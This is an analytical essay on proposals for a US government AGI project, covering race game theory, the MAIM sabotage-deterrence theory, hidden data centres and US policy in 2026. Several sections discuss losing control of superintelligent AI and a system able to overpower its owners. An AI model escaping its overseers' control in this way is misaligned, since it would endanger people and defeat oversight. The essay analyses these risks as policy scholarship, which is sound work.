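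The argument assumes that the lead is real, that the project's leaders know roughly how long it is, and that they would use it for safety work. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Aschenbrenner himself imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A president in that position might well order the project to go faster, and a rival that saw the merger might speed up too.

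A merger would also remove some useful disagreement. When several companies study the same kind of system, one may notice a danger that another has missed, and has a commercial reason to point it out. Regulators could instead require every company to pause at the same point, but Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but claims that leaving the matter to startups would be worse.

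### What if nobody can control the system?

Although their plan is meant to beat China, Harris and Harris take loss of control seriously. They define superintelligence as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, and acknowledge reasons to think nobody could meaningfully control such a system. They write that whether this is true should be a "huge factor" in national strategy. They also accuse today's laboratories of cutting corners on the problem.

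Their project would have to build what they call denial capabilities, AI tools for stopping hostile states from doing certain things. (The details are blacked out.) They point out that such a tool would be useless if it behaved unpredictably or carried out its instructions in ways that did great damage elsewhere. The project should therefore keep assessing how well the best control methods work, and use the results to decide which abilities to develop and when. But they add that it must balance this against the need for speed.

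That balance matters a great deal because the advantage they describe goes to whoever builds *and controls* the system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a crash project the United States has a 50% chance of being first and a 90% chance of controlling what it builds. Its chance of doing both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If a crash project raised the chance of being first to 80% but the hurry lowered the chance of control to 50%, the chance of both would fall to 40%. The country would be less likely to benefit even though it was more likely to be first, and the chance that it had built something it couldn't control would rise from 5% to 40%.

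A state project might improve both numbers if it had a secure lead and used it well. The case for the project depends heavily on this, and neither text offers much evidence for it. Harris and Harris suggest the country might have to start building a secure data centre within months, but leave open whether anyone could control what it produced.

### Whether a government could run it

A state project would need some of the world's most sought-after engineers but would have to offer them worse conditions. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in rural North Dakota. A background check can take months or years. By one measure, based on where people took their first degrees, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might never get a security clearance.

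The project's need for security conflicts with its need for speed. Harris and Harris regard Chinese nationals in American laboratories as a serious espionage risk because the Chinese government can put pressure on their families. But a project that excluded them would lose a large share of the field's talent, and some might end up working for China. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks critics exaggerate how disruptive strict security would be. He says most laboratory work doesn't require direct access to the full model weights, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules.

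The government also buys things slowly. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. In 2024 Musk's company xAI said it had built a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. A new generation of chips arrives every year or two, so a project that bought computers as slowly as the Pentagon buys aircraft would have outdated chips by the time it opened.

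Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, as he says it was with the atomic bomb, and then to act with great force. His example is March 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. Much of that money went out as payments and loans, which are easier to organise than a research laboratory. The vaccine programme is a better example for him because it produced results within a year, although the government paid companies for vaccines rather than taking over the companies.

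### Is AGI more like a bomb or like electricity?

Governments have left most of the technologies their armies depend on in private hands. This is evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim that the project is inevitable because no government would leave so powerful a technology there. No modern army can fight without electricity, steel or computers, which private companies sell to almost anyone. An air force protects a stealth bomber by keeping the design and a few stages of production secret, and doesn't need to own the power stations that supply the factory. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the state controls nearly every step, from enriching the uranium to storing the warhead.

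AGI might turn out to be a general input that an army buys from a company and combines with its own data, tools and plans. Only those additions would be secret. The Pentagon already uses commercial models on classified networks in roughly this way. In that case, nationalising the whole industry would be very expensive and would protect little that the army couldn't protect anyway.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that the hard part of building AI comes at the beginning, not at the end as it does with a bomber. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and a lot of money, but a few engineers can add useful tools to one within months. Anyone who steals the weights therefore has most of what matters. In this respect the weights are more like enriched uranium than electricity, and a state has good reason to guard them closely.

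The disagreement is largely about how scarce the best systems will be. If only one or two organisations can build a system that does the work of many scientists and hackers, governments will probably insist on controlling it. But there is no monopoly for a state to take over if a dozen companies have systems of similar quality and anyone can download one nearly as good. A government that waited until the danger was obvious might act too late.

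### From an essay to a defence bill

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a "Manhattan Project-like" programme at the top of its yearly recommendations to Congress. It asked for long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating for defence orders. It did not call for nationalising the companies or keeping the programme secret, so the proposal was more like a very large subsidy than the original Manhattan Project.

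Congress has been more cautious. The defence authorisation act for 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy, required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on AI more advanced than anything now in use, including AGI. The committee must study the subject and recommend policy.

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that would have the Pentagon assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. Harrigan defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of fields, and his examples include cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement. The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff, security and emergency plans, as well as its effect on relations with other countries. It would not have to cover whether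 anyone could control the resulting system, although other parts of the amendment would require training for senior officers on alignment and control.

Other clauses would have the Pentagon plan how to protect model weights and how to stop the most dangerous systems from spreading. For the second task, officials would look at the rules for Restricted Data, the "born secret" category for nuclear weapons information. If they extended those rules to AI, a private researcher's discovery might become a state secret as soon as she made it. To address the hiring problem, the amendment would also create a special hiring authority, send staff to work at AI companies for at least 90 days, and require yearly reports comparing the Pentagon's pay with the private sector's.

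The House adopted the amendment, No. 153, in July by a voice vote on a package of more than 50 amendments, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The package also covered LED lighting on warships and anaesthesia for children at the dentist. The official one-line summary of No. 153 mentioned tracking China's AI and preparing to counter it, but not a central AGI project. The House Rules Committee linked that summary to Harrigan's original text, so the clause on that project was almost certainly in what the House adopted. But the vote is poor evidence that most members support the idea or even noticed it.

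The House passed the whole bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. A Senate vote to begin debate on its own version had failed on 14 July, MeriTalk reported. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January. Even if the clause becomes law, the Pentagon will only have to assess a project, not start one.

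### How the forecast is doing

Aschenbrenner predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Harrigan asks almost exactly that in his amendment, so this part of the forecast looks correct. Aschenbrenner was also right that the government would become much more involved with the leading companies.

The merger has not happened, and policy has moved in nearly the opposite direction. The Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, and the White House told agencies to use several suppliers. The government also spent much of 2026 trying to remove Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, from its systems, which it would be unlikely to do if it were preparing to bring the best researchers together in a single organisation.

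The money is also far short of the trillions of dollars he forecast Congress would provide for chips and power. The administration's 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is much more than the $9 billion the spy agencies wanted for chips, and enough for a serious computing centre. But it was part of a separate $350 billion package that Congress had not passed by mid-November.

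Aschenbrenner's deadline of "2027 or 2028" runs until the end of 2028. The larger difficulty is deciding what would count as the project he predicts. He allows for one that is private in name and tied to the Pentagon by ordinary defence contracts, so a few more agreements like those of May 2026 might be enough on a generous reading. If the prediction requires a single merged laboratory at a secure site, there is no public sign that the project has begun.

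## Why would rivalry push states to put speed before safety?

States that fear each other can end up racing even if neither wants to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel less safe and arm in turn, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. The dilemma is worse when outsiders can't tell defensive steps from offensive ones. This is a particular problem with AI because the same model might find flaws in a country's own software or in someone else's. If the United States moved its best researchers to a guarded site to stop spies from stealing model weights, China could see the move as preparation for a bid for dominance. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* says that what one side considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression.

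People disagree about whether an AI arms race exists. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was far too small to count as one. That argument is weaker now that the US administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, although there is still no public record of a Chinese crash programme. But two states could race without an arms race in this sense if each thought that finishing first was very valuable.

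The security dilemma explains why such states might hurry, but not how much safety they would give up. A little game theory helps with the second question.

### How careful can the leader afford to be?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's AI matters. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

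A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard is indifferent between the two when

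s − d = s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s = d/e. If the leader is more careful than this, the laggard does better by overtaking. If the leader is less careful, it runs a risk it doesn't need to run. So the leader settles on d/e, or on total safety if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result without the algebra, and it does follow from their assumptions.

A lead of 0.2 is the head start a team would gain by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. The chance of disaster, 1 − s, then depends heavily on how much the teams mind losing:

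| Leader's advantage (d) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the laggard could overtake it by setting its own safety just under 0.5. The laggard would do so, because overtaking would be worth about 0.5 to it and letting the leader win only 0.35. At an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions. It still loses, but the threat of being overtaken forces the leader to lower its safety to 0.2.

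Nobody knows how to measure a real country's d or e, so these percentages are not forecasts. But the model shows why we can't predict how safely a leader will behave from the size of its lead alone. This matters for Aschenbrenner's argument that a merged American project would have room to slow down. A merger might well lengthen the lead over China, but it might also convince China that losing would be intolerable. If the merger doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

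Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk. The paper's formulas put the risk of disaster at 42% with two teams and 67% with five, if chance decides which team is most capable, enmity is 1 and capability matters fairly strongly. This is an argument for mergers, although merging American companies with each other would still leave at least two countries in the race.

### Could hiding progress from a rival make the race safer?

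Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information could make a race more dangerous. They compared three situations, with each team's capability drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill and resources matter a lot compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
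|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, because it assumes it is probably behind. A dangerous winner is then fairly unlikely, since both teams would have to be weak. When both capabilities are known, even two very strong teams will cut corners if they are close. That makes full information the most dangerous case in the middle column. In the right-hand column, where the teams care less about losing and cutting corners counts for more, it is safer for them to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

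This gives some support for hiding a programme's progress from a rival, but not for other kinds of secrecy. The model leaves out the public, legislatures and outside researchers, so it can't show that hiding a programme from them would make it safer. It also assumes that each team correctly judges how capable its rival might be. A state that knows little about a rival's secret programme may imagine it to be much more advanced than it is, as American officials did with Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

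The most capable team doesn't always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance (capability minus safety, as before) makes victory very likely, and measure this with a number m. The chance that team 1 beats team 2 is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

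where k₁ and k₂ are the teams' performance levels. With a performance lead of 0.2, a team wins about 55% of the time if m is 1 and about 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the leader's safety is again d/e.

Luck generally makes the race safer because giving up safety no longer guarantees a win. It also affects whether the race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, the race is more dangerous when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but only if m is above about 6. When m is about 6, a performance lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77% of the time. When luck matters more than this, openness between the rivals is safer because a weak state can see that it is far behind and has less reason to gamble.

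Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races are less decisive early on, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, rivals should be open about their capabilities at first and more guarded later. Where AI is on this scale is unclear. Companies can often predict roughly how much a model will improve if they train it with more computing power, which suggests a decisive race to the next model. But nobody knows whether the same methods will lead to superintelligence.

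The historical evidence for the effect of information is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly and set off a space race, while South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals. But the United States had by then had nuclear weapons for decades and had no reason to race South Africa to build one. The two cases show how the model might apply but do little to test it.

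### What the models leave out

The most important simplification in the models is probably the assumption that safety work always slows development. An army has little use for a system that ignores its orders, so some work on control would also help a state win. If a lot of safety work is like this, the temptation to neglect safety is weaker than it is in the models. States would still be tempted to skip slower precautions, such as taking six months to investigate a strange test result in a system that otherwise works well.

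The models also assume that everyone knows how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, but experts disagree widely about this for advanced AI. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary won't believe he is trading safety for speed, and may rush even with a comfortable lead.

In the model, each team also chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real governments can pause, spend more, steal a rival's work, sign an agreement or attack a project before it is finished. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps, including spying and the option of staying out of the race. They also describe *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race over time. In that model, a bigger gap between the rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This is a serious problem for the idea that a large American lead would make everyone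 safer. If China saw defeat as a catastrophe, a large lead might make it more willing to use a system it didn't understand.

### Technology roulette

In the basic racing model, a losing state can't cause a disaster. Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, thinks this assumption is badly wrong for real military technology. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, he accepts that the American military has good reasons to seek better technology than its opponents have. But he argues that superiority isn't the same as security, and he expects the country's defence and intelligence agencies to lose control of their own creations more than once.

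Superior weapons can deter an enemy from attacking, but they don't prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to other states, whose safety standards Danzig expects to be lower and less well funded than America's. A virus or AI system that escaped from a foreign laboratory could then harm Americans however far ahead the United States was. Danzig therefore thinks that no state can make itself safe by winning the race, and that each advance is likely to increase the number of dangerous systems in the world.

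Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for something like this in a version of their model where the loser's safety matters too. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because it bears all the loss of speed from its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Each side takes half the precautions it would take in the basic model if neither knows its capability, enmity is 1 and both sides' precautions count equally, unless the basic model already produced more than enough safety.

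Danzig also doubts that keeping a human "in the loop", by requiring a person to approve what a system does, will help much. That person usually relies on the system to describe the situation. As Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) explains, a commander might still decide whether to retaliate, but against the wrong target. People may also have to take over at the worst possible moment. In 2009 a sensor fault on Air France flight 447 made the autopilot disconnect over the Atlantic. The startled crew had full control of a flyable aircraft but stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

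The report explains why accidents will happen better than it estimates how often they will happen or how bad they will be. Danzig acknowledges that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, and he sees no way to eliminate them. He wants the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents, and to design systems so that people can recover from failures. He also wants the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems through shared reporting, contingency plans and treaties. This follows from his view of accidents, but it is politically very difficult because it means helping a rival run its weapons programmes more competently.

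### The Manhattan Trap

Danzig's warning applies to almost any powerful technology. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more specifically that the reasons people give for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They grant their opponents' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. They then give three reasons why a race would be disastrous for the states in it.

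The most immediate danger is war. If a rival believes that an American project will leave it defenceless, it has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The rival might hold back if it could steal the technology and keep up, but then the United States would have no decisive lead. If it held back because it expected to win, the race would be too close for either side to risk slowing down for safety.

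Loss of control is the danger that most directly links their argument to the racing model. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. But a sudden jump would also leave researchers very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked on the new system, and a system that could overpower every foreign military could presumably overpower its owner's too.

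Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory might destroy the democracy the race was supposed to protect, especially if the project had developed the system quickly and in secret.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and races only out of fear. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make holding back the best choice in every case, but the text makes the intended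 meaning clear.)

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races, so holding back is better when p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that an agreement could work even if inspectors were far from perfect.

In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead. To change its mind, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build the system, and inspectors would have to be very good to provide that assurance. If the total danger of racing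 were 60%, say because of the risk of war, it would need to be only a little more than 40% sure. Leaders therefore have to believe that racing is more dangerous than trusting the other side before they will hold back.

There are several ways that belief could fail:

- Officials might expect a large advantage but not a decisive one. They would still have a reason to compete, while a rival would have less reason to start a war over it.
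- A leader might welcome the concentration of power. It is a cost to the country's citizens, but the person who expects to control the system may see it as a benefit. The model treats the state as one actor and so misses this.
- Other states might not be able to tell that a superintelligence project exists. Katzke and Futerman expect its data centres to be easy to spot, but a company might train such a system in a data centre it already uses for commercial models. They acknowledge that a treaty would be harder to enforce if future training runs needed less computing power or could be spread over many sites.

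None of this makes racing wise. The argument against it is convincing to someone who accepts both assumptions and takes loss of control seriously. It is much less convincing to someone who wants ordinary military superiority and thinks the technology will be manageable, which seems closer to how the present American government talks.

### What Washington says

Trump says the Super Intelligence Force is meant to keep America leading the world in what he calls super intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it won't act as an AI research laboratory, so despite its name it is not a state AGI project.

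Its head, the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who once ran the US financial markets regulator. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (Hindustan Times, *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). He said that coming second would increase known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, while coming first would help the country deal with them. The Pentagon is well represented on the Force, with Emil Michael as one of three vice chairs and Pete Hegseth as a member.

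Clayton's remark is about what the racing model calls enmity, or how bad it would be for a rival to win, and leaves out the chance that the winner's own system causes a disaster. A complete argument for speed would have to compare the two. On 29 September, Trump told industry executives that "we have a very big lead", The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reported. If he is right, the United States should be able to be more cautious than if the race were close. A defender of speed could reply that the lead exists only because American companies have moved fast, or that it is smaller than Trump thinks.

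The Force may yet make that comparison. Its report is due around 1 February 2027, though its work can be extended. Its charter also requires it to review how the government hears about hacks and other AI incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing powers. But officials told the Journal that it would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risks. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. The department's task force concentrates on crime and on misuse by foreign states and others, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

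The administration responded similarly when leading figures in AI called in September for a slower pace. Trump rejected new regulation and backed voluntary controls with outside audits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the warnings of human extinction alarmist and unhelpful, and said that the laboratories had to accept responsibility for safety. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reported that by early December the companies had promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee was to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. These checks could catch some dangerous mistakes, but a company or country that stops to fix them still risks falling behind rivals that carry on.

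### Is falling behind a safety risk?

A more serious argument supports Clayton's view. If a careful state slows down, a careless one may build the system first, with weaker precautions. Suppose a careful state has a 50% chance of winning the race, and the chance of disaster is 10% if it wins and 70% if its rival wins. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 40%. If hurrying raises the careful state's chance of winning to 80% and the chance of disaster if it wins to 30%, the overall risk falls slightly, to 38%.

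But the rival may hurry too. If its chance of disaster rises to 90% and it regains enough ground to cut the first state's chance of winning to 70%, the overall risk becomes 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 48%. Both states are now more reckless, and the world is worse off than at the start. The argument for speed therefore depends on the rival being much less careful and not reacting much. The security dilemma is a reason to doubt that the rival would hold back, and each side tends to assume the worst about the other's safety standards without good evidence.

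The argument for speed is stronger when it is limited to using AI that already exists. A government that is slow to do this may leave its computers open to attack and have few staff who understand the systems its enemies use. Danzig has since said, in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that the Pentagon doesn't need a wake-up call about AI but needs "to get out of bed". This is compatible with his earlier warning, because a military can use AI to repair its software without rushing to build a superintelligence. NSPM-11's demand for rapid adoption is easier to defend on these grounds than a crash programme would be.

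A leading state can also try to reduce the danger from its rival directly. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides would keep to the deal without enforcement because each would gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. But the United States would have to give useful technology to the rival it most fears, which would be hard to accept for officials who think the main danger is coming second.

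## How would rival states respond to a secret project?

A government that feared sabotage might try to finish its project before rivals found out about it. A foreign intelligence service would probably spot a very large new computing centre, but it would have much more trouble finding out what the computers were doing. In the meantime, the rival state's response would depend largely on what it assumed they were doing.

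### What would give a project away?

Only a few companies make the chips that frontier training needs, so a rival can try to count the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), investigators can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace many of the others. About a million would remain unaccounted for, which sets a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because a site with the power of just 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) would already be a large project, and the paper describes such a site as difficult but not impossible to conceal.

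Electricity use could also help reveal a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which might show up in an analysis of the power grid. But a state could generate its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much. A million H100s in one place would need about 1,300 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear power reactor supplies, so the largest projects would be harder to power without the grid. Rivals couldn't tell from power use alone whether a site was training a secret model or answering questions from the public.

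Builders could put the computers underground, where the digging might look like mining or ordinary civil engineering. They could even use the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible underwater, though only in demanding conditions. Sensors would rarely detect the heat except in very shallow or calm water, but they might detect the sound. A finished underwater site would be harder to find than an underground one, but its construction would be harder to hide, and ships coming to make repairs might reveal it.

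Researchers can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. This clue would be weaker today because AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret.

Most of these signs reveal a project's size. To learn its purpose, a rival needs spies, leaks or intercepted messages. A single source may know only one part of a compartmentalised project, and some sources lie or exaggerate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists ways to hide chips even from inspectors inside a declared site, such as putting them in secret rooms or moving them during the visit. The hardest case is still a secret contract with a company that already has a data centre, because the company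 wouldn't need to hide its chips.

A rival would therefore probably learn that something big was under way well before it knew how advanced the work was.

### Racing harder or stealing the weights

A rival state might speed up its own work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that the story of a race comes mostly from Americans. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, and proof of a secret American project would be far more persuasive than speeches. They base their view of China on its public behaviour, so they can't rule out a hidden Chinese programme.

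For a rival state, stealing the model's weights could be faster than racing to build its own model and safer than attacking the project. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 article by Wildeford and Delaney, argued that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. But copying the model might not be enough, because China has fewer advanced chips to run it on.

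As Katzke and Futerman noted, a rival that can steal the technology has less reason to attack. A classified project that kept spies out would therefore remove one of the rival's least violent options. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models.

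### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of how states would respond is based on sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calls the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

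If one state gets close to superintelligence alone, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project, even if they have no idea whether that state will keep control of the system. If it does, it may be able to dominate every other state, and if it doesn't, the others may die along with it.

Rival states also have the means to sabotage a secret project, because frontier AI needs huge data centres, which are hard to protect, and company security is poor. Rivals could begin by spying and then secretly damage a training run. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the computers or their power supply, bomb the data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder, in which each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next.

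A government that expects all this should decide that a bid for superintelligence isn't worth starting. But the threat can deter it only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous and the state running it knows roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without humans. Hendrycks has said this would probably take months and that rivals could detect it. The threat of sabotage is also supposed to persuade states to accept inspections, so that nobody has to depend on spies alone.

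This is why Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan-style project. They think its supporters assume that China would accept either permanent inferiority or the risk of extinction. They expect rivals to find the site by satellite and regard the project as a bid for world domination, so a project meant to make the United States safer would make it a target. They still want the country to compete in AI and to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

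MAIM conflicts directly with the case for a classified project. Aschenbrenner wants a site that China's spies can't get into, whereas MAIM requires projects to stay visible and easy to damage. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, suggests that a government that wanted MAIM to work might choose not to build security strong enough to stop the best foreign spy agencies. It might also put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Either policy would probably be hard for a government to announce.

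### Is there a clear line to cross?

AI improves gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point in America's progress China would decide that it had gone too far. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), calls this the problem of "salami slicing". AI already helps researchers build better AI, and its share of the work should keep rising smoothly, so there may be no particular day on which a rival can say that the line has been crossed. Making a model better at ordinary programming would probably also make it better at AI research, even if nobody intended that.

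Abecassis also finds the argument circular. A state needs inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the line, but it is supposed to get those inspections by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it. The threat gives the state little leverage if it can't tell when its rival has crossed the line. He thinks the state would have to threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, which amounts to blackmail.

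Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats don't have to be precise to deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states can explain their limits in talks, and that a small early attack would serve as a warning. They also say that in most forecasts an intelligence recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

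The reply shows that a vague threat can work, but a vague line is also easier to cross by accident. That risk is fairly low for attacks on a power grid, because a country can hardly black out its rival without meaning to. With AI, a laboratory could cross the line by letting its systems take over the last few research tasks, without anyone in government treating this as a foreign policy decision.

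### Would sabotage work?

Even a successful attack might only slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice damage before training finished and could go back to an earlier saved copy. Malware that destroyed hardware would be unlikely to reach every chip before someone turned off the power. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, likely affected only about 11% of those it could have hit. In war games he took part in, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress, only more slowly. He admits that a few games are a small sample.

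He thinks delay alone won't deter a government that believes it is competing for control of the world. Rivals would also have to threaten to punish it by attacking targets outside the AI project, which is much more likely to lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar point about well-protected projects in *Against racing to AGI*. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on missiles, and they consider that dangerously unstable.

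Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful. Trying to make a project sabotage-proof would take a government money and time, which would slow its research. The government would also reveal its intentions if it kept building up its defences and refusing to talk after several warnings. This is reasonable, but it changes the theory behind MAIM, which was originally that states wouldn't attempt to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept here that a determined state might continue.

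Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of chips in large data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have more time to act. The world would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, which is easier for MIRI to accept because it wants to be able to halt AI development anyway.

### Would anyone attack a nuclear power?

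In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so at least one state already treats data centres as targets in war. But the UAE and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would risk retaliation from a nuclear-armed state.

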